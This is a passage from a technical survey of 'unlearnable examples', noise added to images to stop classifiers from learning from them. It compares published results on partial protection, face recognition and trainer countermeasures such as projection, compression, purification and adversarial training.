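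In all eight of these mixtures, the network did better than with the clean images alone, by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with their own error-minimising noise and got less consistent results. At 80% coverage the mixture reached 82.15%, compared with 79.22% for the clean part alone, but at 70% the mixture reached only 82.99%, compared with 85.25%. In their clean-only runs, 30% of the data also gave a better model than 40% did, so chance differences between training runs must be a point or more. The protected images probably help a little, but the exact amount is uncertain.

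At 90% coverage, Liu and colleagues report 70.37% for the mixture and 69.36% for the clean images alone. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, a paper on noise that survives blurring, report 85.21% and 82.64%. The papers are far apart on how good a model 5,000 clean images can produce, probably because of different training recipes, but they agree that the other 45,000 add little. (Cai and colleagues' figures at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% are identical to Huang and colleagues', so those don't count as a second measurement.)

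The protected images help more when the trainer starts from a pretrained network. Li, Xu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. With 80% of the data protected, adding the protected images raised accuracy from 73.88% to 80.52%, and with 90% protected, from 67.57% to 77.28%.

Whether partial coverage is a failure depends on the purpose of the noise. Under Liu and colleagues' definition of unlearnable data, a model trained on 30% clean and 70% protected images should do only as well as one trained on the clean 30% alone. Error-minimising noise nearly meets this definition when the network is trained from scratch. But making scraping unprofitable would require almost everyone to protect their images.

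### Why partial coverage does so little damage

Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, in the paper that introduced the linear-surrogate method PIL. Suppose a share $p$ of the training images carries noise. Let $L_u$ be the average loss on those images and $L_c$ the average loss on the clean ones. The training program follows the gradient of the combined loss, so one small step of size $\alpha$ changes the clean loss by about

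$$\Delta L_c \approx -\alpha\,\nabla L_c\cdot\big[\,p\,\nabla L_u+(1-p)\,\nabla L_c\,\big]$$

They then assume that the two gradients are always orthogonal, meaning that their product $\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u$ is zero. The noised images then neither help nor hinder learning from the clean ones, and the formula reduces to

$$\Delta L_c \approx -\alpha(1-p)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2$$

The update is the one that training on the clean images alone would give, but smaller. At 80% coverage, each step makes a fifth of the progress. But an epoch on the mixture has five times as many steps as an epoch on the clean images, so the clean images have about the same influence per epoch.

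The algebra is right, but the evidence for the assumption is mixed. That evidence is the previous section's comparison between gradients of the same images with and without noise. For error-minimising noise, the similarity was still 0.234 in the third epoch and settled near zero only around the fifth. For autoregressive noise, it stayed above 0.97 for the first four epochs. A positive similarity means that the noised images help the network learn from the clean ones, which may partly explain why the mixtures do slightly better than clean images alone.

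Liu and colleagues also measured this on networks trained entirely on noised images. The assumption is about mixtures of noised and clean images, where the network also learns to recognise the pictures, so its gradients could behave differently. The assumption also concerns two separate sets of images, whereas Liu and colleagues compared two versions of the same images.

But strict orthogonality may not be necessary. The noised images would undo what the network learns from the clean ones only if their gradient pointed clearly the other way. At 80% coverage, with both gradients equally long, the formula requires a similarity below −0.25, and the lowest that Liu and colleagues measured for error-minimising noise was −0.117. Once the network can classify the noised images by their noise, the loss and gradient on those images are also tiny, so the gradient's direction hardly matters. This is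 Huang and colleagues' original zero-gradient idea, and it explains partial coverage better than full coverage.

The formula describes one small step and the loss on clean *training* images. It doesn't predict test accuracy, which falls as clean images become scarce because the network has less to generalise from. The formula also covers only noise whose gradients meet the assumption, so it doesn't rule out other noise that could do serious damage at partial coverage, although Liu and colleagues present the lack of such damage as a fundamental property of unlearnable data.

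Some other kinds of noise work better when only part of the data carries them. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) describes a method designed for partial coverage, which lowered accuracy by at least 20% more than earlier methods at 80% coverage, 15% more at 60% and 10% more at 40%. Those figures are for an owner who knows the trainer's clean data, which someone posting photos doesn't. Lu and colleagues' slow method, which approximates the owner's real goal, also lowered accuracy by more than five points when the trainer still had every clean image. Both methods are designed to damage what the network learns from other people's data, whereas error-minimising noise only makes the images that carry it less useful.

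### One class at a time

Random coverage leaves some clean images in every class. Huang and colleagues also tried adding noise to all the CIFAR-10 training images of birds and to nothing else. With class-wise noise, the trained ResNet-18 misclassified almost all clean test images of birds. Sample-wise noise was somewhat less effective. The other nine classes were hardly affected. Protecting several classes at once gave similar results.

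The network mistook birds for other things but not the reverse, as we would expect if it had learned a shortcut. Every training image labelled "bird" carried the noise, so the network could learn to answer "bird" when it detected the noise. Clean test images don't have the noise, so the network almost never answers "bird", whatever the image shows.

Two later papers repeated the test with their own noise. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy dropped to nearly zero on the protected classes, while the unprotected classes kept most of their accuracy. Liu and colleagues also measured the network's confidence, which stayed high on the nine clean classes, but its predictions for birds were uncertain and close to random.

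The trainer may not notice that the model has failed to learn a class. Losing one class out of ten lowers average accuracy by at most ten points, but losing one out of a thousand lowers it by only a tenth of a point. In the second case the noise doesn't deter the trainer, because the model looks fine. It still protects that class, which may be all its owner wants.

*Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) similarly concludes that "only those who adopt the technique will get protected". The conclusion is based on pet photos in which some classes were clean and the rest protected. The protected classes contributed almost nothing to training.

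The protection can fail if the trainer also has clean images of the protected class. Clean bird images lack the noise, so the network has to learn what birds look like to classify them, and it can then recognise birds at test time. In the 80% coverage test, the roughly 1,000 clean images left in each class were enough for 87% accuracy. Huang and colleagues didn't vary the number of clean images within a single protected class, so it isn't clear how few would defeat the protection, for example, whether ten clean photos of a person would be enough alongside 200 protected ones.

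Clean images are often easy to find. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) points out that a trainer who can't use someone's protected face photos can collect new ones. Old photos and photos posted by friends would do. If these are similar enough to the originals before the noise was added, a classifier trained on them can recognise the originals too. The paper adds that even a small, unlabelled or rather different collection can help, because the trainer can use it to repair the protected images.

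### Noise computed on other images

An owner who protects only one class usually doesn't have the other images the trainer will use, so the noise has to work outside the dataset the owner computed it on.

Huang and colleagues' class-wise ImageNet patterns, described earlier, protected CIFAR-10 well after the first epoch but less well during it. The researchers think this is because CIFAR-10's classes are broader, so a pattern made for hummingbirds may suit birds in general less well. They also added the patterns to only four CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, car, ship and truck). The ResNet-18 failed to learn those four and did as well as before on the other six.

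Cai and colleagues moved noise between more datasets. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on images with class-wise error-minimising noise from another dataset.

| Noise computed on | Added to CIFAR-10 | Added to CIFAR-100 | Added to house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 21.80% | 24.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.27% | – | 9.64% |
| House numbers | 14.31% | 6.25% | – |

The patterns from house numbers work surprisingly well on CIFAR-10. Digits do not look like animals or vehicles, so Huang and colleagues probably did not need to pair zebras with horses. The likely reason is that a class-wise pattern works mainly by repetition, since even random patterns eventually ruin a network when each class has its own. This also makes the transfer results less impressive. Showing that the computation itself carries over would require comparing transferred patterns with random ones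 early in training, when error-minimising noise has its advantage.

Sample-wise noise transfers less well between datasets. Cai and colleagues tested two sample-wise methods, including Liu, Wang and Gao's game-theoretic one. When they added noise made for CIFAR-100 or for a house-number dataset to CIFAR-10, the trained networks reached about 94% accuracy, as they would have without the noise.

Huang and colleagues had more success with sample-wise noise because their test was easier. They computed noise for the ship images in CIFAR-10, then added the noised ships to CIFAR-100 as an extra class, so each image kept the noise made for it and only the other classes changed. Early in training the network recognised up to 60% of clean ships, perhaps because ships share features with some CIFAR-100 classes, but by the end it had lost this ability. Early stopping probably wouldn't have preserved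 it, because a trainer would choose the version with the best average accuracy over all 101 classes, not the one that was best on ships.

This is close to the situation of a person with a photo collection. They can compute noise for their own photos by using a public dataset for the other classes, and the trainer's dataset can contain other data in place of the public dataset.

### Faces

Huang and colleagues combined these conditions in a study of face recognition. The trainer used WebFace, a collection of photos of 10,575 people, with 80% of each person's photos for training and 20% for testing. Fifty of these people, chosen at random, were assumed to want to stay out of the model. Huang and colleagues computed the noise for these fifty using a ResNet-18 and photos of 100 people from another collection, CelebA. They then replaced the fifty people's training photos with noised versions and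 left the other 10,525 people's photos clean. The trainer's model was a different, larger network, an Inception-ResNet.

The first task was recognition, in which the model treats each person as a class and names the person in a clean photo. It was right 86% of the time for unprotected people and 16% for the fifty protected ones. This is the bird test on a larger scale. The protection is substantial but incomplete, because guessing among 10,575 people would be right about 0.01% of the time. If each person counts equally, the protected people lower the model's average accuracy by only a third of a percentage point.

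The second task was verification, in which the model decides whether two photos show the same person. The network turns each photo into a list of features, and the system accepts the pair if the lists are similar enough. Verification doesn't use the classes, so neither photo has to show someone from the training set.

Huang and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a random pair of photos of one person gets a higher similarity score than a random pair of photos of two different people. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The researchers used 6,000 pairs, half of them showing the same person.

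With fifty people protected, verification still worked well on those fifty, though not quite as well as on the others. The network had learned to distinguish faces using clean images of the other 10,525 people, and it could apply this to anyone. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 2,622 people were enough to train a good face-feature extractor. That is about a quarter of the people in WebFace, so training would probably still have worked if the other three quarters had used the noise.

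Face verification failed only when everyone's photos carried the noise. A second network, trained on a fully noised WebFace, had an AUC of 0.5321, compared with 0.9975 for one trained on clean photos. The test pairs came from another collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, so this result isn't strictly comparable with the one for partial noise, but the gap between them is far too large for the change of test set to explain.

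Verification is the more worrying task for the people the method is meant to help. A face-search service also compares features, so it needs a network that works well on faces in general and one identifiable photo of the person. It doesn't need to train on that person's photos. The 16% figure applies to a model trained to identify a fixed set of people from their own photos.

Oh, Park and Lee (2026) suggest in *Unlearnable Faces* that even the recognition result depends on how the trainer prepares the photos. They pasted WebFace faces onto photos of places to resemble ordinary pictures, in which the face fills only part of the frame. They protected all 25 people in the training set. The trainer cropped out each face and resized it to 112 by 112 pixels, as face-recognition systems normally do. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the cropped faces.

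| Noise | Accuracy on clean photos |
|---|---|
| None | 72.8% |
| Error-minimising, over the whole picture | 70.1% |
| Error-minimising, on the face only | 37.0% |
| Computed through a simulated crop and resize | 6.8% |

Noise over the whole picture gave almost no protection, because cropping removes everything outside the face and resizing blurs the fine patterns that remain. The noise did work in a separate test with 50 people, full-size faces and no cropping, where it reduced accuracy from 70.0% to 7.4%. Even when photos showed only a face, shrinking them from 224 to 112 pixels let accuracy reach 35.7%, compared with 75.3% for clean photos.

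Oh and colleagues restored the protection by including the crop and resize in the noise calculation, so that the surrogate receives images processed in the same way as those the trainer's network will receive. The noise then consists of broader patterns, which survive the resizing. It also protected the pictures against three other networks, whose accuracies were between 4.4% and 9.1%. Compressing the pictures first, as many websites do on upload, raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 6.8% to 20.8%. These tests all involved naming people from a fixed list, so they don't show whether the method solves the problem with verification that Huang and colleagues found.

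## How a trainer can undo the noise

In Oh and colleagues' face tests, routine cropping and resizing removed much of the protection, although those steps weren't aimed at the noise. A trainer who suspects that a dataset carries noise can do far more by testing several countermeasures. A few hundred clean, labelled images are enough to tell which one gives the most accurate model.

### Averaging a class

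Class-wise noise has a weakness however the owner computed it, because every image of a class carries the same pattern. If a trainer averages all 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats, the differences between individual pictures mostly cancel, but the pattern keeps its full strength. Averaging shrinks the typical variation of a pixel value from 0.25 to $0.25/\sqrt{5000}$, or about 0.0035. The noise can shift each value by up to 0.031, about nine times the remaining variation.

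The average also contains the average cat picture, a vague blob on a vague background, which the trainer can't easily tell apart from the noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked at class averages for two other kinds of noise: Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise, which consists of coloured blocks, and One-Pixel Shortcut, which changes the same pixel in every image of a class. The blocks and the pixel showed up in the averages, but they were blurry and mixed with features of the pictures.

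Subtracting the class average from each training image doesn't help. Accuracy was 13.05% for the synthetic noise and 12.62% for One-Pixel Shortcut, close to guessing. The trainer doesn't know the class of a test image, so can't subtract the matching average from it. The test images therefore differ systematically from the training images. In effect, the trainer has replaced the owner's class-wise pattern with a new one, the negative of the class average.

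### Orthogonal projection

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a better way to use the same weakness. A linear classifier finds the patterns, and the trainer then removes them from every image in the same way, whatever its class. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the noised images. For CIFAR-10, its weights form a table $W$ with 3,072 rows and ten columns, one column per class. Class-wise noise predicts the label much better than the picture does, so the columns come to resemble the noise patterns.
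2. Compute an orthonormal basis $Q$ of these columns. This is a set of ten directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, that covers the same space as the original ten columns.
3. Subtract from each image $x$ the part that lies along those directions:

$$x_r = x - QQ^{T}x$$

4. Train the real network on the resulting images $x_r$.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the noise pattern is $(+0.03, -0.03)$, so that $Q$ is the single direction $(0.71, -0.71)$. The noise turns the image $(0.50, 0.40)$ into $(0.53, 0.37)$. The part of the noisy image along $Q$ is $(0.08, -0.08)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0.45, 0.45)$. The part of the original image along $Q$ is $(0.05, -0.05)$, and subtracting it leaves the same result. The trainer can therefore remove the noise without seeing the original. The subtraction also removes the difference between the two pixels, which is a serious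 loss for a two-pixel image, but a CIFAR-10 image loses only ten directions out of 3,072.

The table gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column is for adversarial training, a countermeasure that takes more computation and is explained below.

| Noise | No countermeasure | Orthogonal projection | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.37% | 90.16% | 87.16% |
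| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.49% | 89.98% | 85.56% |
| Random, class-wise | 10.03% | 90.37% | 86.36% |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 25.75% | 87.99% | 86.18% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56% | 65.17% | 85.64% |
| Error-maximising, sample-wise | 7.96% | 14.74% | 85.32% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 13.03% | 84.09% |

After projection, images with class-wise error-minimising noise are as useful for training as clean images projected in the same way. Projection requires the trainer to train a linear classifier, which is tiny compared with the network, for 20 epochs and do one matrix calculation.

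Projection removes less of the sample-wise noise, because one direction per class captures only what the patterns in that class share, not how they vary between images. The 65.17% is still far above 24.56%, and Zhu and colleagues got 71.70% with the same method. Projection barely helps against error-maximising and autoregressive noise, because the linear classifier's weights look much like those it learns from clean images. Projecting them out therefore removes real features and leaves the noise in place.

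Projection works less well with many classes, because it removes one direction for each. On CIFAR-100, it reduces accuracy with clean data from 74.14% to 26.78%. With class-wise error-minimising noise, it raises accuracy from 1.72% to 41.83%, so after projection the noised images are more useful for training than the clean ones. This is probably because a linear classifier trained on clean images has no noise to fit, so its hundred directions are the ones that best describe the images, and projection removes them. Projection should harm larger images less, because they have many more directions.

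The first step can also detect the noise. A linear classifier can fit only 54% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, but 100% of them once they carry error-minimising noise in either form. Perfect training accuracy from such a simple model is therefore good reason to suspect the data.

### Augmentation and greyscale

Most trainers augment their images, which means varying them at random during training so that the network sees more variety. As well as Fast AutoAugment, Huang and colleagues tried three techniques that go beyond the standard shifts, crops and flips. Cutout blanks out a square of the image. CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels. Huang and colleagues report these accuracies for a ResNet-18:

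| Augmentation | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 19.93% | 16.42% |
| Cutout | 19.30% | 14.62% |
| CutMix | 22.40% | 16.19% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 42.70% | 22.89% |
| Mixup | 58.51% | 17.63% |

Mixup recovers a lot of the accuracy lost to sample-wise noise but almost none of the accuracy lost to class-wise noise. When Mixup blends 70% of a cat image with 30% of a truck image, it blends their labels in the same proportions. With class-wise noise, the cat and truck patterns are also blended in those proportions, so the noise still predicts the label exactly. Sample-wise patterns match each other less closely, which may be why blending disrupts them more. The size of the effect is uncertain. For error-minimising noise with Mixup, Liu and colleagues measured 48.26% accuracy, while Zhu and colleagues measured only 27.22%.

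Converting the images to greyscale works much better than any of these. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it raised the accuracy of models trained on error-minimising data from 24.82% to 89.15%. Clean images converted the same way gave 88.84%, so the noise no longer had a measurable effect.

The usual greyscale conversion adds up about 30% of the red value, 59% of the green and 11% of the blue. If the noise raises red by 8 and lowers green by 4, the grey value hardly changes. The noise therefore seems to carry most of its information about the label in differences between the colours. Liu and colleagues support this with another result, in which randomly swapping the colour channels, which also disrupts these differences, raised accuracy to 57.64%. Greyscale conversion has no such effect on Fowl and colleagues' error-maximising noise, where accuracy stayed at 19.38%. It also suits a trainer who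 wants to recognise faces better than one who wants to tell birds apart, since colour matters more for birds.

The owner faces a trade-off between resisting projection and resisting augmentation. Class-wise noise resists augmentation because its patterns are consistent, but that consistency also lets a linear classifier find them. Varying the patterns hides them from the classifier but makes them more vulnerable to augmentation. For example, Huang and colleagues' mixture of two patterns per class held up much less well against Fast AutoAugment than a single pattern did. The owner must choose one form before publishing, and the trainer can then try both countermeasures.

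### Compression

JPEG, the most common format for photos, makes files smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice. It divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each wave. Lower quality settings round more coarsely, which reduces many faint waves to zero. Noise within 8/255 is designed to be faint, so it is the sort of detail JPEG tends to discard.

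Liu and colleagues compressed the CIFAR-10 training images at different quality settings, where 100 is the best:

| JPEG quality | Clean images | Error-minimising noise | Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90.99% | 25.75% | 26.17% |
| 70 | 89.74% | 44.15% | 29.94% |
| 50 | 87.87% | 55.12% | 34.72% |
| 30 | 87.67% | 70.94% | 40.20% |
| 10 | 83.90% | 80.94% | 79.34% |

At quality 10, error-minimising noise lowers accuracy by only three points, and the damage that compression does to the pictures lowers it by about seven more. The synthetic noise survives stronger compression, probably because its large uniform blocks resemble the coarse waves that JPEG preserves. Zhu and colleagues found compression even more effective, with 86.30% accuracy on error-minimising data at quality 30, just below the 88.17% for clean images. The two papers' results differ by 15 points at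 quality 30, so the quality setting a trainer needs is uncertain, but both papers show that strong compression removes most of the protection.

### Purification with generative models

A trainer can also clean the noised images with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise gradually. The trainer adds enough random noise to mask the owner's pattern, then uses the model to remove both. The result looks like the original picture, but the model has filled in some small details. Zhu and colleagues tested AVA, a diffusion-based method from 2023, and got 86.62% accuracy with error-minimising data, compared with 89.15% with clean images put through the same process.

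D-VAE, from 2024, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The code is too short to hold everything, and D-VAE uses this limit to separate the noise from the picture. Training on error-minimising data treated with D-VAE gave 91.42% accuracy, compared with 93.29% for clean data. The method from *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* uses other pictures to repair protected images, and it reached 90.93%.

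These are the best results against error-minimising noise without a loss of colour, only about three points below ordinary training on clean data. Purification takes more effort than greyscale conversion because someone has to train the generative model first, but anyone can then use the cleaned dataset as normal.

### Adversarial training

Huang and colleagues recognised in their original paper that adversarial training defeats their noise. Researchers developed this technique to make networks resistant to adversarial examples. At every training step, the program first alters each image to raise the network's loss and then updates the weights on the altered images:

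$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|a_i\|_\infty\le\rho} L\big(f_\theta(x'_i+a_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x'_i$ is a published image, $a_i$ is the alteration, and the radius $\rho$ is the most that $a_i$ may change any pixel value. This objective has a minimisation and a maximisation, whereas the owner's has two minimisations.

If a network has begun to recognise cats by their noise pattern, the quickest way to raise its loss is to remove the pattern. When the radius is at least as large as the noise bound, the alteration can cancel the pattern completely, so having learned it no longer helps the network. The shape of a cat's head involves much larger differences in brightness, which the alteration can't erase. The network can therefore reliably lower its loss only by learning such features.

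The argument also has an exact form, which *Better Safe Than Sorry* develops into a theory. The clean image $x$ differs from the published image $x'$ by at most $\epsilon$. If the trainer's radius is also $\epsilon$, the clean image is one of the candidates in the maximisation, so

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\ \le\ \max_{\|a\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'+a),y\big)$$

A network with a low adversarial loss must therefore also have a low loss on the clean originals, which it has never seen. This holds for any noise within the bound, however the owner computed it. But training may not reach a low adversarial loss, and the later kinds of noise are designed to exploit this.

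Huang and colleagues got about 85% accuracy with adversarial training on their noised CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 95% for ordinary training on clean ones. Adversarial training itself causes most of that ten-point gap, and the noise causes only one or two points. In the projection table, adversarial training reaches only 87.16% on clean data, because it stops the network from using small but useful details.

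A smaller radius costs less accuracy and often suffices. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, trained a ResNet-18 at several radii on images with a noise bound of 8/255:

| Trainer's radius | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: noised | ImageNet, 100 classes: clean | ImageNet, 100 classes: noised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 80.66% | 1.26% |
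| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 76.20% | 74.88% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 72.52% | 71.74% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 69.68% | 66.90% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 66.62% | 63.40% |

On the larger ImageNet images, a radius of 1/255 is enough to raise accuracy from 1.26% to 74.88%, within six points of ordinary training on clean data. The result for CIFAR-100 is similar. The noise is evidently more fragile than the cancelling argument requires, since a change of 1/255 can remove only an eighth of a pattern that uses its full bound.

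Fu and colleagues explain the failure by extending Huang and colleagues' idea that a model learns little from images with a low loss. Error-minimising noise keeps the loss low in ordinary training, but the alterations push it back up. As Fu and colleagues increased the radius, the loss curve for noised images eventually matched the curve for clean ones.

When only part of a dataset carries error-minimising noise, adversarial training can also make the protected images almost as useful as clean ones. With ordinary training, they add little to what a model learns from the clean images. Fu and colleagues put the noise on 80% of CIFAR-10 and trained adversarially with a radius of 4/255. Accuracy was 89.10%, compared with 79.41% for the clean 20% alone and 89.51% for a fully clean dataset.

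Owners could respond with stronger noise. When Huang and colleagues raised the noise bound to 24/255 and kept the trainer's adversarial training radius at 8/255, accuracy fell to 79%. The trainer can't easily match this bound, because adversarial training has trouble converging at 16/255 or 24/255. Even on clean images, Liu and colleagues got only 60.15% accuracy at 16/255. However, noise of 24/255 is nearly a tenth of the full pixel range and much easier to see, which is a problem for an owner who wants a presentable photo.

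The main drawback for the trainer is time. Each step of the search for the worst alteration takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so training takes roughly four times as long with a three-step search and eight times as long with a seven-step search. Liu and colleagues argue that slowing the trainer down this much is already "a practical victory" for the owner. This argument has some merit for noise that resists faster countermeasures, as their own PIL noise resists greyscale conversion, but little for the original error-minimising noise, because a trainer can counter it by converting the images to greyscale, which takes almost no computation.

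An owner can defeat adversarial training by changing a pixel more than the training allows for. One-Pixel Shortcut changes a single pixel with no limit on the size of the change, and adversarial training on such images reached only 11.77% accuracy in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' tests. Projection removes the changed pixel and restores accuracy to 87.94%. When the owner combines One-Pixel Shortcut with error-minimising noise, adversarial training reaches 12.22% and projection reaches 39.43%. The combination is much harder to undo than either part alone, but it no longer keeps every pixel's change too small to notice.

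### Robust error-minimising noise

Fu and colleagues tried to keep the loss low even when the trainer alters the images. Their robust error-minimising noise (REM) adds the trainer's maximisation to the owner's objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_{\|a_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\ L\big(f'_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+a_i),\,y_i\big)$$

For each candidate noise $\delta_i$, the program searches for the alteration $a_i$ that most raises the surrogate's loss. It then changes the noise to lower that loss, and trains the surrogate on the altered images. The extra search in this min-min-max objective makes REM much slower to compute than the original noise.

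Fu and colleagues point out that the method can work only if the noise bound $\epsilon$ is larger than the radius $\rho$. If $\rho \geq \epsilon$, the alteration can be exactly $-\delta_i$, which restores the clean image. The worst-case loss then can't fall below the loss on the clean image, whatever noise the owner chooses.

Noise from this objective alone fails against random crops and flips, which let accuracy recover to between 91% and 92% at a trainer's radius of 2/255. Fu and colleagues therefore also apply random crops and flips while computing the noise, and choose noise that works on average across them. This lowered accuracy at the same radius to about 25% to 31%, depending on the radius they had assumed when making the noise.

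The version that assumes a radius of 4/255 limits accuracy to 30.69% when the trainer uses 2/255 and to 48.16% at 4/255, compared with 71.43% and 88.62% for the original noise. The protection depends on the network. At 4/255, a ResNet-50 reached 40.65% and a DenseNet-121 reached 81.48%, only two points below its accuracy on clean data. The protection also weakens quickly as the radius grows. With 80% of the images protected, including them in training did not improve accuracy at 2/255, but raised it from 79.41% to 88.09% at 4/255.

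Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Stable Unlearnable Example* that the noise's robustness comes entirely from training the surrogate on altered images. Optimising the noise against the worst alteration weakened the protection. Their stable error-minimising noise (SEM) is optimised against random alterations instead, which take much less computation because they need no search. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison at a radius of 4/255, accuracy was 29.77% with SEM and 39.45% with REM.

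A trainer can defeat both methods by changing a few settings. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran adversarial training on REM images with a radius of 8/255, a three-step search and a different schedule for the step size. They reached 87.07% accuracy, almost the same as the 87.16% for clean images. Fu and colleagues had tested radii only up to 4/255. The failure at 8/255 follows from their own argument, since the trainer's radius then equals the noise bound and the trainer's alteration can cancel the noise completely. Zhu and colleagues confirm the failure for both methods, with 85.99% accuracy at 8/255.

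The versions designed to resist adversarial training can be worse against other countermeasures. Liu and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 90, which barely changes a photo. After compression, training on data with the original error-minimising noise gave 25.75% accuracy, while training on REM data gave 67.21%.

### MI-UE and the trainer's choice of countermeasure

MI-UE, the 2026 noise that makes the network represent images of the same class similarly, does better at large radii. The table gives Zhu and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, including those for UER, a method that picks the augmentations that raise the loss most.

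| Countermeasure | Clean images | Original error-minimising noise | REM | SEM | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 24.17% | 22.94% | 14.78% | 9.95% |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 89.77% | 84.29% | 39.45% | 29.77% | 31.79% |
| Adversarial training, 6/255 | 87.54% | 85.42% | 81.91% | 86.82% | 45.55% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 85.10% | 84.57% | 85.99% | 85.99% | 70.56% |
| Orthogonal projection | 88.82% | 71.70% | 29.61% | 23.72% | 19.29% |
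| UER | 93.28% | 91.41% | 69.63% | 70.53% | 67.14% |
| Compression | 82.71% | 82.78% | 82.59% | 81.86% | 81.35% |
| Diffusion model (AVA) | 89.15% | 86.62% | 86.28% | 87.30% | 86.18% |
| Autoencoder (D-VAE) | 93.29% | 91.42% | 86.38% | 88.55% | 84.86% |

MI-UE's 45.55% at a radius of 6/255 is impressive, because REM and SEM have almost no effect there. But the trainer chooses the radius, and moving to 8/255 raises accuracy by 25 points. That is still 14.5 points below the accuracy on clean data, so MI-UE is the only one of these four noises that substantially lowers accuracy at that radius.

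The highest figure with a countermeasure in each column matters most to the data owner, because a trainer can try every countermeasure. For MI-UE that figure is 86.18%, reached with the diffusion model. MI-UE protects the data better than the original noise does, but the trainer gets a good classifier either way. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that compression and purification remain an unsolved problem, perhaps inherent to the whole approach.

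Noise aimed at adversarial training has the opposite problem, as it does little to stop ordinary training. ENTF, a method from 2023, pushes each image away from the centre of its class in the network's features. It limits adversarial training at 8/255 to 75.72% accuracy, but ordinary training on the same images reaches 91.96%.

### Bayes-error noise and the word "provable"

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, start from a different quantity. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data:

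$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1-\max_c\, p(c\mid x)\,\big]$$

If 80% of the examples that look a certain way are cats and 20% are dogs, the best possible classifier will label them all "cat" and be wrong 20% of the time. The owner tries to alter the images so that the classes overlap more and even the best possible classifier makes mistakes.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so the program estimates them. It runs each image through a ResNet-18 and compares the resulting features with those of all the other images. The estimated probability of "cat" is the share of cats among the others, with more similar images counting for more. The program then changes each pixel by at most 8/255 to raise the estimated Bayes error. On CIFAR-10, the estimated error rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

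A ResNet-18 trained entirely on images with Bayes-error noise reached 28.12% accuracy, so this noise is no stronger than error-minimising noise at full coverage. It is much more effective on mixed data. When half of the training set was noised, accuracy was 69.68%, compared with 91.16% for training on the clean half alone. Error-minimising noise in the same mixture gave 92.51%. Bayes-error noise therefore harms what the network learns from other people's clean images. A trainer who suspected this could discard the noised half if there were a reliable way to identify it.

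Accuracy reached 74.5% with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 21.5% below ordinary training on the original images and call the resulting model largely unusable. But in the other papers, adversarial training at a radius of 8/255 reaches only about 81% to 87% even on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the noise itself probably accounts for 6 to 13 points of the gap. MI-UE reduces accuracy by slightly more than that.

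The word "provably" in the title refers only to a theorem that, with a small enough step size, the estimated Bayes error of the altered data won't be lower than that of the original data. The theorem doesn't establish how much the estimate will rise, and it sets no limit on the trained model's accuracy on clean images.

The difference matters because Bayes error limits accuracy on the data it describes, here the altered images, but the trainer wants to classify clean ones. For example, if 40% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, no classifier can match many more than 60% of them. Yet one of the methods described earlier learned from such labels and got more than 90% of correctly labelled test images right.

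A second theorem says that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of examples grows, but its guarantee is far too loose for images. Part of the error limit is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma^{d/2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the number of features and $\sigma$ the distance over which two examples count as similar. The limit also contains a term that grows with $\sigma^2$, so $\sigma$ has to be small. For 50,000 images, 512 features and a $\sigma$ of 0.5, the expression above is about $10^{75}$. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem says nothing useful in this case. The noise may still work well, but the evidence for that is the experiments.

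*SoK* also lists Provably Unlearnable Examples, a method that lowers a certified measure of how learnable the data is. The proof concerns the certificate, and its usefulness to a data owner depends on whether the trainer's model and methods meet the certificate's assumptions.

### Noise designed against many countermeasures

Two methods from 2026 try to resist several countermeasures at once. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute one set of changes to the pixels and another to the colours, using several pretrained networks as surrogates. They report that models trained on the altered images have lower average accuracy than with 12 earlier methods, under seven countermeasures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Part of the gain comes from stronger noise, since the colour changes are meant to increase its intensity.

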